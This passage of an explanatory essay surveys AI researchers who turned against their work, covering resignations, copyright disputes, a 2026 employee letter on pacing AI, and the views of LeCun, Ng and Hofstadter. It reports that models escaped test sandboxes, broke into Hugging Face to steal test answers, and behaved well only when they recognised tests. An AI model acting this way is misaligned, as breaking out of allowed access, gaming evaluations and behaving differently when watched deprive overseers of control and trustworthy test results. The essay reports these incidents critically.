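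Bengio's own theory, though, gives some reason to be suspicious of his hope. He says people, himself included, drift towards thoughts that make them feel good about their work. His work is now Scientist AI, and he told 80,000 Hours that deciding to do something saved him from anxiety. Results from trained models would be much better evidence than his confidence.

### Leave or stay?

Bengio addressed his October letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He argues that safety teams aren't slowing the race enough, partly because their work can conflict with the company's main aim of releasing the next model. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had given speeches much like his at the Security Council, but he thinks they don't behave like people who believe they have a choice. He rejects the claim that America must win the race against China, and each company's claim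 that only it would use the technology morally. He concludes that people who put safety first should leave, and he would like some of them to join LawZero or groups like it.

He concedes there are real reasons to stay, above all that staff have far more information and resources than anyone outside. They also have some influence. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to support international work on tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. There would have been no such statement if they had all resigned in June. Fortune reported in September that, partly in response to the statement, OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents involving their models. Both companies were reportedly also working on more powerful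 models.

Wiblin gave Bengio another argument for staying at the AI companies. If the current course has a 50 percent chance of disaster, and fixing the worst faults in existing models would cut that to 10 percent, those fixes would remove 40 percentage points of risk, while a perfect new method could remove only the last 10. People inside the companies are best placed to make those fixes. Bengio doubts that the fixes will keep working, because the models are getting better at detecting tests. But he also says that researchers should pursue both approaches, which is hard to reconcile with asking everyone who cares about safety to leave the companies where people work on one of them.

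The better advice probably depends on the job. Someone who can delay a dangerous release, or who sees incidents that outsiders don't, has a good reason to stay. That reason is weaker for someone whose safety work mostly makes the next model easier to sell. One resignation also does little if the company can hire a replacement. But Bengio was writing to many people, and it would be hard to replace many who left at once.

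In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes staying in the field by moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are. Benton left some weeks before Bengio's letter and gave a similar reason, that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that many of his students seem to agree with him about the danger but worry about salary, family and status. He acknowledged that changing course is easier for someone already established, as he was.

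## Why are people who build today's models resigning in public?

Most of the people who have publicly resigned from AI companies since 2023 were less established than Hinton or Bengio. Jacob Coxon was 27 when he left Anthropic, and Suchir Balaji was 25 when he spoke out against OpenAI. Each had worked on one part of a system built by hundreds of people, so neither could speak as its inventor. Some who resigned also gave up money, because AI companies pay staff partly in shares that they receive only after staying for a set time.

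Insiders like these have recent knowledge that Hinton and Bengio lack, such as what colleagues say in private and which teams get enough computing power. They have used this knowledge to object to quite different things, and the earliest of these complaints did not concern extinction.

### Whose work is in the training data?

Ed Newton-Rex resigned from Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, in November 2023 because he disagreed with its position on copyright. That autumn, the company had told the US Copyright Office that training on copyrighted work without permission was fair use. Newton-Rex, a British composer who had spent about a decade working on programs that write music, ran the company's audio team. The team's product, Stable Audio, turns a written description into music. They trained it on recordings from a stock-music library, which had agreed in return for a share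 of the revenue.

Fair use is the part of American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Newton-Rex relied mainly on the market effect, arguing that a model trained on songs can produce new songs that compete with them, so the copying hurts the people whose work made the model possible. He did not object to music generators themselves, and in January 2024 he founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies companies that get permission for their training data.

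Balaji spent nearly four years at OpenAI, where he helped gather and organise the web text for GPT-4. He told the *New York Times* in October 2024 that he had at first assumed the company could use anything freely available online. After ChatGPT came out he thought harder about the law, and he left in August 2024. In an essay on his website he went through the four factors and, like Newton-Rex, stressed the effect on the market. He cited a study in which visits to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 12 percent after ChatGPT's release. A programmer who gets an answer from ChatGPT has less reason to visit the site whose answers helped train it. Balaji died in November 2024. San Francisco's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, which his parents dispute.

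Both companies replied that training is fair use. Stability AI called it transformative, meaning that it turns the works into something with a new purpose, because the model learns patterns from many works and uses them to make new ones. OpenAI said that its use of publicly available data followed long-standing precedents, and that the principle was fair to creators and necessary for innovation.

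The dispute is largely about whether competition counts as harm when the new work copies nothing in particular from the old one. Two federal judges in California disagreed about this in June 2025, within days of each other. William Alsup, in a case against Anthropic, thought authors could no more complain about such competition than about schools teaching children to write well. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had offered too little evidence of harm, but he thought that in many cases a flood of competing works would make the training illegal. (Alsup also ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a library of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.) So a judge has taken seriously the argument about markets made by the two men who resigned, though it has not won outright. Anyone could have made that argument, but Balaji also knew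 first-hand how OpenAI collected the text.

### Two departures from safety teams

Jan Leike had helped invent the main method that companies use to make language models behave well. In 2017, while at DeepMind, he worked on it with Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others. They wanted to train programs on tasks that people can recognise but can't easily turn into a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one each time. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score that predicted these choices:

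chance that a person prefers A to B = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the reward model predicts that a person will choose A about 73 percent of the time. When people choose differently, the training procedure adjusts the scores. The robot practises whatever movements the reward model scores highly. It learned the backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. OpenAI later used the same approach on language models, with written answers in place of clips, and this was a large part of what made ChatGPT usable.

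The method needs a person who can tell which answer is better. If a model writes a program too long for anyone to check, people may reward code that only looks right. This problem would be worst with machines smarter than their makers, and in July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to work on controlling such machines. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

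Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI disbanded the team, and *Fortune* later reported that the company had never provided the computing power it promised. Leike's complaint about computing power was unusually useful because other people could check it. He wasn't against building advanced AI, and by the end of May he had joined Anthropic.

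Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic is much harder to interpret. He led a team that tried to stop the company's model Claude from helping people make biological weapons and from flattering users into false beliefs. In February 2026 he published a resignation letter warning that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and other crises. According to The Frontair View's *The Poet Who Saw Mythos First*, he wrote that he had seen how hard it was for people at Anthropic to act on their values, and that staff faced constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". He ended the letter with a poem by William Stafford, and planned to study poetry and move back to Britain.

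People on the internet made fun of the letter, and one called the AI safety resignation "a distinct literary genre". Sharma didn't name a decision he thought was wrong, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had lowered its standards or he had simply had enough. He may have had good reasons to be vague.

### The escapes and the July letter

PBS reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test answers.

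*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter to the US government, came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026). The signatories were worried about AI systems that do AI research, with each generation helping to build the next, the process I. J. Good described in 1965. They wrote that this could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results.

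The AI workers asked for the tools needed to slow down, but did not yet ask anyone to do so. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains why the companies can't slow down by themselves. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Each might agree to slow down if the others did too, but it would need a way to check that they weren't secretly carrying on. Some experts therefore compare the tools to the inspections that make nuclear arms control possible.

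OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did Leike. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a rough count, made when the letter had about 1,100 names, of the share of staff who had signed: 9.8 percent at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. These percentages are approximate because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

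The letter had to be mild enough for a chief executive to sign. It opens by saying that AI could make the future much better but that this "is not guaranteed". Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, objected that experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is nearer 2 percent or 90 percent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter understates the danger but thought it was deliberately and rightly vague, so that people with different fears could all sign. But a signature shows support only for having the option to slow down. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote in a personal comment that an indefinite ban might soon be necessary, while others who signed were against stopping at all.

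### Coxon's seven posts

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage in making a language model, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and gains most of its knowledge and much of its ability. Unlike Leike and Sharma, who had worked on making models safer, he had spent three years helping to make them more capable.

The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi printed his seven posts in full. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. In his view, many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation, while people at Anthropic understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He also claimed that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound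 sensible in the press express fear in private.

Coxon thought incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement between American companies more likely. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he said might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He ended by asking other researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without rigorously understanding its mind, and urged them to demand different conditions instead of quietly carrying on with their work.

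The posts don't describe a moment when he changed his mind. In an interview with Axios the next day, he explained why models had become harder to monitor, which was half of what he called his breaking point. He said models now recognise when they are being tested and reason about it, and that this had become "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". This can seriously distort safety tests. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5 percent of real tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. Its testers will see misbehaviour only 0.5 percent of the time, and will conclude that it misbehaves a tenth as often as it really does.

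The other half was the pressure to win. Coxon said that people under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also said that fear of OpenAI and of China sometimes seemed excessive and helped people justify pressing on. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that people could lose effective control of events by the end of 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*.

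He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. That seems to conflict with his charge that the company was acting irresponsibly. He most likely objected to the race itself, not to any broken rule. If so, he was a good witness to what his colleagues believed and how models behaved in tests, but he had no special evidence on whether the race would end in disaster.

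Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He pointed out that he no longer stood to gain if Anthropic's value rose. He still owns equity in OpenAI, but a ban on better models would presumably lower its value too. His finances are a reason to think he is sincere, but they have no bearing on whether he is right.

### Colleagues who agreed

Several of Coxon's colleagues backed him in public, which hadn't happened on this scale after earlier resignations. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, besides giving his estimate of more than 10 percent, said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more worried. Nolan reports that Marks said researchers have no reliable way to align AI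 systems, only ways to "nudge" them towards better behaviour. Joe Benton, who was still at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

These replies strongly support Coxon's claim that people building AI are afraid of it. They are weaker evidence for the claim that AI is likely to kill everyone, because Hubinger and Marks had seen much the same models and heard much the same arguments as Coxon. Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey, which considerably understates how worried Hubinger was. The typical machine learning researcher in that survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad from loss of control of AI at 10 percent, but the question set no deadline, while Hubinger meant the next decade.

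Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, was more shocked by Hubinger than by Coxon. He titled his piece *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. The title describes what Hubinger wrote unfairly, but Newport's reaction is understandable, because most companies would not be allowed to sell a product that their own safety staff gave a one in ten chance of killing everybody.

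### The case against Coxon

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports openly available models, gave the most detailed criticism in his newsletter, Interconnects. He thought Coxon was sincere but considered extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He was more concerned about disasters such as cyberattacks on essential infrastructure. He also said that staff at the leading companies, especially at Anthropic, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their view of progress.

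AI now writes a lot of code and does mathematics better than people, and believers in a fast takeoff conclude that it will soon improve itself in every other respect. Lambert's main technical objection is that models are still weak in intuition and creativity, and that companies have to decide how to divide limited computing power among competing experiments. Faster coding speeds up only part of the work. If coding takes up half of a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project still takes 55 percent as long as before. This obstacle gets smaller as AI takes over more of the other half.

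A reader answered that the attack on Hugging Face had shown a loss of control without any self-improvement. Lambert thought the agents in the 2026 incidents were trying to do their assigned task by means nobody expected, and he found that reassuring. Wiener would not have been reassured, because this was exactly the behavior that worried him in 1960.

Other critics asked what the resignation was for. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) argued that Coxon could have done more good by raising his concerns inside the company, unless Anthropic was ignoring him. An AI reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that warnings like his leave people anxious and unsure what to do. That complaint is fair for ordinary readers, because the request Coxon made was to researchers at AI companies.

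Some people saw a media campaign. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts that cover AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Coxon had evidently arranged the publicity in advance, but people often do that when they have something to announce, and it doesn't make the announcement false. Lambert agreed that there was coordination but doubted that anyone involved had expected so much attention.

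### Why this one?

By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views, about 28 times as many as Leike's. Paddo thinks it spread because people still working at the companies confirmed what it said. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, puts more weight on timing. Americans had turned against data centres during 2026, and at least 71 percent of respondents in the polls he cites opposed having one built near them. There was hardly any such opposition when Hinton left Google in 2023. Lambert also points to the Hugging Face attack and AI's recent successes in mathematics, one of which OpenAI announced the day Coxon resigned.

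Lichtenberg also describes an information cascade, in which people copy each other's judgement instead of using their own. Suppose each reader has a private hunch that is right two times in three, and can see what earlier readers did. If the first two endorse a warning, the third should endorse it too, even against her own hunch, because two hunches outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a million endorsements can contain no more information than the first two. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so we can't judge from the size of Coxon's audience whether he is right.

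All these explanations fit, and one viral post can't show which mattered most. Sharma's letter appeared just as public opinion was turning against data centres, which suggests that public unease wasn't enough by itself. But the letter was also vague, and the agents hadn't yet broken into anything.

### What followed, and what was already happening

Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei published an essay arguing that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (quoted in CP24, *Anthropic CEO calls for ‘pacing the frontier’ of AI race*, 2026). The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Coxon, who is 27, seems to have changed his chief executive's mind in less than a week.

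The earlier dates make this doubtful. Amodei had written in January that substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". But in June Anthropic said that the world ought to have the option to slow or temporarily pause development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and in July Amodei signed the employees' letter. Most of the change had therefore happened before Coxon resigned. Amodei went from wanting the option to wanting to use it after the resignation, and Coxon may have hastened that last step. But in his essay Amodei also mentioned the Hugging Face attack and how fast AI was starting to improve itself, and either could have been enough to persuade him.

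Coxon can't have caused the first pauses either. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by late July, Altman had said the Hugging Face attack forced OpenAI to pause its own training, and that companies might have to pace development while society adapted. The July letter contributed to later pauses, but those pauses were limited. On 28 August, eleven days before Coxon resigned, OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than any it had released.

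Politicians reacted to Coxon quickly, but several were already working on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence, which paddo says he was already drafting, and Representative Lori Trahan had recently introduced her own bill on advanced models, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who rarely agrees with Sanders, called the risk "scary as hell". The clearest effect of Coxon's resignation was probably this attention from both parties. He made it easier to discuss a slowdown that some of the people in charge had already begun to consider.

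### The careful developer

Amodei agrees with Coxon about much of the danger but still runs an AI company, Anthropic. The company argues that somebody will build very powerful AI anyway, and that having a careful developer among the leaders is safer than leaving the field to careless ones. It says a company at the frontier can study the most capable models, show that safety measures are practical, and be taken seriously by governments. Shane Legg made much the same case to Yudkowsky in 2008.

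The argument depends on how rivals respond. Suppose a careless developer working alone has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. A careful developer then joins the race, wins half the time, and has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster when it wins. The overall risk falls to 15 percent. But if the competition makes both developers hurry, and their risks rise to 30 and 15 percent, the overall risk becomes 22.5 percent, which is higher than if the careful developer had stayed out. Nobody knows the real figures. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, evidently thought the race was now doing more harm than Anthropic's care could make up for, and Bengio wants safety-minded researchers to leave for similar reasons.

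Anthropic's history can support either side. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, and Leike continued his research there after he lost confidence in OpenAI. But it also became one of the two companies in the race that Coxon described.

They disagree most sharply about who should decide. Coxon wrote that a gamble on this scale "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", the staff messaging service. OpenAI had said in June that no single company should set the pace and that democratic governments must make the rules, but it kept training models before any such rules existed. In his essay, Amodei doesn't ask for training to stop. By paddo's account, Anthropic would choose its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch. The evaluators could at least report whether Anthropic slows down when a competitor doesn't.

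## What do the reversals have in common, and why did most colleagues not follow?

Coxon's colleagues at least shared his fear. Most AI researchers have never issued a public warning, although they used the same models as Hinton and Bengio and could read the same arguments. Either the builders who turned against their work experienced something their colleagues didn't, or they drew a different conclusion from the same evidence.

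### What set them off

Most of the builders named more than one trigger. The table puts first the one that each seems to have stressed most.

| Builder | Main trigger | Others they named |
|---|---|---|
| Wiener | Military use of research, after Hiroshima | Programs that learned to beat their makers |
| Bar-Hillel | Failure of the method | None |
| Weizenbaum | How people treated ELIZA | The Vietnam War; Mumford's criticism of technology |
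| Winograd | Failure of the method outside the blocks world | The arguments of Dreyfus and Flores |
| Russell | An argument about badly chosen objectives | None |
| Redmon | Military use of object detectors | Loss of privacy |
| Hinton | How easily digital models share what they learn | A jump in capability (PaLM explaining jokes) |
| Bengio | A jump in capability (ChatGPT and GPT-4) | Russell's argument; fear for his grandchild |
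| Coxon | Pressure to win the race | Models that recognise tests |

Nobody in the table turned against their own work because of an accident. Before the summer of 2026 there were few serious ones to cite, and Coxon mentioned that summer's break-ins mainly as a reason American companies might now agree to slow down.

Arguments alone rarely changed anyone's mind. Bengio had followed Russell's argument in 2019, Weizenbaum had called computers dangerous in 1965, and Redmon was making uneasy jokes about military customers two years before he announced that he had stopped his research. Bengio's excuse for doing nothing was that human-level AI was decades away, and after GPT-4 he could no longer use it. Several of the others probably also knew the objection already and then lost their reason for ignoring it. Russell and Yudkowsky are exceptions, since no outside event seems to have pushed them.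 This account relies on the builders' memories, and people tend to remember a turning point even when they changed gradually.

### Who can afford to say so

Wiener, Weizenbaum, Russell and Bengio were all in their fifties and had secure university posts when they published their warnings. Hinton was 75, had sold a start-up to Google ten years earlier, and was retiring anyway. Coxon was 27 and gave up shares in Anthropic, though he kept some in OpenAI.

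Security like this doesn't explain why the older men changed their minds, because Yann LeCun has just as much of it and did not change his. He is 66, holds a chair at New York University, and shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Security explains much better who speaks up. Weizenbaum's colleagues thanked him in private, Bengio's students worry about their salaries, and Hinton thought people censor themselves while they work for a company. Hubinger and Marks did speak while employed, but they work for a chief executive who largely agrees with them.

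Builders' lives outside AI may affect what they believe about their work. Newton-Rex judged music generators from a composer's perspective, and Weizenbaum judged his university as someone who had fled Nazi Germany. But many other AI researchers compose music or have fled dictatorships, and nobody has counted how many of them turned against their work.

### What LeCun thinks is missing

LeCun told James Manyika of Google, in a conversation that the journal *Daedalus* printed, that he has "no question" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026). Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that he thinks this is possible in five to ten years with other designs, which is within the range Bengio gave in 2023.

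Yann LeCun doesn't expect language models to lead to intelligent machines. In a 2023 interview for TIME's *Yann LeCun*, he called them an "off-ramp" from the highway to that goal. His first reason is that a language model can give every possible next word a probability because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video. Even a 100 × 100 grey image with 256 possible shades per pixel can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with about 24,000 digits.

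LeCun's alternative is called JEPA, for joint-embedding predictive architecture. One network, the encoder, turns each frame into a list of numbers, and another network predicts the list for the next frame. Training reduces the

error = distance between the predicted list and the list the encoder makes from the real next frame

The encoder can therefore leave out unpredictable details, such as the flicker of leaves, and keep the direction a car is moving. The main difficulty is that an encoder can also reach zero error by giving every frame the same list, without learning anything.

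LeCun's second reason is that a machine needs a world model, which predicts the state of the world after a given action. A machine with a world model can try out plans in advance and search for the best one, while a pure language model just produces one word after another. LeCun grants that some systems generate many answers and pick the best, but he calls this a very primitive search and says such systems are no longer pure language models. This concession is significant because much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from companies' systems that aren't pure in this sense.

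He also thinks correcting models by hand can never cover enough questions. Companies pay experts to write good answers to common ones, but users always ask others that nobody anticipated, and a model that seemed clever can suddenly produce nonsense.

LeCun has underestimated before how much a machine can learn about the physical world from text, as Bar-Hillel did with the box in the pen. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Language models were getting this right within about a year.

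### Safe by design

LeCun told TIME that he had thought for years about how to make intelligent machines safe, and that Hinton and Bengio could not imagine how to do it. In LeCun (2024), *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, he presented machines that would plan with a world model and remain "steerable and safe". Roughly, such a machine would choose

best plan = the plan that does the task at the lowest cost, among those whose predicted results break no guardrail

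Suppose a household robot can clear a table in 20 seconds by sweeping everything into a box, or in 90 seconds by carrying each thing away. If a guardrail forbids breaking glasses and the world model predicts that sweeping will break some, the program can't select the faster plan, so the robot has to take the slower one. In a language model, training would only discourage the faster plan.

Bengio's proposed agents would work similarly, with a predictor that estimates harm and a rule that rejects harmful actions. He and LeCun disagree mainly about how hard it is to get the rules right. LeCun thinks it is like writing laws for people, which societies have long done. But people look for loopholes in laws, and courts can close them only because the people who find them are not much cleverer than everyone else. The robot's guardrail also fails whenever its world model wrongly predicts that the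 glasses will survive.

LeCun would expect engineers to find such faults by testing. He told TIME that nobody built the first transatlantic jet and immediately put a thousand people on it, and that jets became safe through decades of careful work. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died during those decades. The comparison is reassuring if early failures of AI are also limited in size, but Hinton and Bengio fear a failure that people can't recover from. The Korean reporter 박 (2026) quotes LeCun in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* as saying this is unlikely because AI develops gradually in several fields, so no superhuman machine will appear suddenly.

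He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. He thinks this wish evolved in social, hierarchical species, and he cites orangutans as intelligent animals that lack it. (Adult male orangutans do fight over females, so another animal would have been a better example.) His argument counters the view that intelligent beings naturally want power, but it doesn't address Russell and Hinton's point that control is useful for almost any task.

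### LeCun and Ng in 2026

LeCun left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). The events of 2026 have not made him more worried. He told Forlini (2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*) that he has "zero concerns" about the agents that broke out of their tests. He said the agents were doing what people had asked, and he blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which companies test them. Marks, describing the same kind of incident, said that nobody had asked the models to hack their way out. Both descriptions are accurate, since people had set the task but not the method. LeCun sees the method as a security fault that engineers can fix, while Marks sees it as a sign that developers can't yet make models behave as intended.

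In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun pointed out that AI can prove theorems while robots still struggle with chores that a ten-year-old does without training (金融界, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*, 2026). According to 박, he also said at the event that current AI mostly replays knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software. That exception matters because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, so a machine that was good at nothing else might still speed up the development of its successors.

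His position on today's models is not entirely consistent. 박 reports that he said developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. But in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he wanted machines that are safe "by design not by fine-tuning", and according to the description of a podcast interview, *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, he calls language models intrinsically unsafe. He probably means that fine-tuning is good enough for models he considers too limited to do much harm. If he is wrong about their limits, his doubts about fine-tuning are a reason to worry about these models.

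LeCun and Bengio both fear that a few people will use AI to gain too much power. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that concentrated control of proprietary AI was "a much bigger danger than everything else". His remedy is to let everyone have the models, which would make it harder for one company to dominate but would also let anyone remove the guardrails.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and taught machine learning online to millions of people, is another prominent builder who didn't turn against his work. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that a better comparison was a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe. Ng still calls the extinction warnings science fiction and describes them as a public relations wave meant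 to shape regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). He said the same to a US Senate forum in 2023.

LeCun, by contrast, called such warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both views could be right if the warnings frighten customers but also help large companies get rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Neither view explains Hinton's warnings, since he had left Google and had no product to sell.

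### Hofstadter, who had doubted the method

Unlike Hinton and Bengio, who had always believed in neural networks, Douglas Hofstadter had not expected much from them. Hofstadter, the American cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), counts as a builder because he and his students wrote programs that make analogies. One program, Copycat, worked on puzzles such as what *ijk* should change to if *abc* changes to *abd*.

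Douglas Hofstadter recalled in a June 2023 interview, excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, that the computers of his youth were so rigid that one typing error could ruin a program. He had thought it would take hundreds of years to build anything like a human mind from them. Now he found it traumatic to watch "your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He was terrified that machines would soon eclipse people, and said he thought about this practically every day.

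He was especially surprised that language models are feed-forward networks, in which signals travel in only one direction. His book *I Am a Strange Loop* had explained the self in terms of loops, and he would never have thought that a network without them could produce deep thinking. Readers of the excerpt pointed out that there is a loop of sorts, because a language model adds each word it produces to its input and runs again. It can therefore work from what it has already written, much as a person works from notes. His theory may be less damaged than he thought.

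The shock was also less sudden than the interview suggests. Decades earlier, he had been frightened when a roomful of music teachers mistook a computer program's imitation of Chopin for the real thing. Like Bengio, he had dismissed the larger worry because the goal seemed far away.

Hofstadter's reversal shows how strong the new evidence about capability was, because it convinced someone who had no stake in neural networks. His reversal is weaker evidence about danger, since he said it was unclear whether the machines would destroy humanity, and much of his distress was about people becoming unimportant. In The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023), he also called it "a deep mistake" to treat systems that know the world only through text as reliable authorities, a view LeCun would share.

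### What the other researchers think

Experts' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe cover almost the whole scale. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists LeCun at 0 percent, Hinton at about 50 and Yudkowsky at almost 100. (Hinton explained in 2024 that his own impression was above 50 percent, and that he quotes a lower figure because other experts disagree.)

Most researchers are somewhere between LeCun and Hinton. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, and about 15 percent of them, 2,778 people, answered. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

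ChatGPT came out between the 2022 survey and the newer one. In 2022 researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. A year later the date was 2047. The newer survey covered more venues, but researchers from the two conferences in the earlier one answered much like the rest, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the change. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similar, however, was 5 percent both times. The jump in capability that changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds evidently led their colleagues to expect powerful AI sooner, but not to think it more dangerous.

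These percentages are not very reliable. Nolan reports that the typical answer in 2022 rose from 5 to 10 percent when the question was specifically about people losing control of AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. The narrower question probably brought a specific story to mind, which made extinction feel more likely.

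Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the reasons behind such estimates. He turned common objections from 42 interviews with AI researchers into nine statements and asked experts how far they agreed with each. He wrote to 1,090 people, and 111 responded. Of the respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least 20 percent must have agreed with both, which is reasonable, since someone can take a danger seriously and still think Yudkowsky exaggerates it.

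The experts' answers formed two clusters. One group saw future AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and the other saw it as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group knew less about safety research. Among experts familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 15 percent thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

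Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments, but his evidence is weak. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that most goals give a machine reason to seek things like self-preservation) had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the view that the risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. The safety researchers knew somewhat less about ordinary machine learning, so LeCun could make the same complaint about them. Judging by the averages in the paper, there were only 7 safety researchers, and there were 14 people from industry.

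The survey also included a small experiment. Each participant read a warning by Russell, Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that didn't mention extinction, then rated the statements again. Their opinions hardly changed. Only 87 people remained by then, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. But the result fits the builders' histories, in which reading an argument was seldom enough to change their minds.

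### Bias or honest disagreement?

Bengio accuses his former self of motivated reasoning, and the same may be true of colleagues who haven't followed him. The usual psychological explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's own behaviour. In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith gave students very dull tasks, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that the tasks were fun. When later asked for their real opinion on a scale from −5 to +5, the $20 group rated the tasks at −0.05 and the $1 group at +1.35. Festinger argued that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while the students who got $1 had no such reason and so came to believe what they had said.

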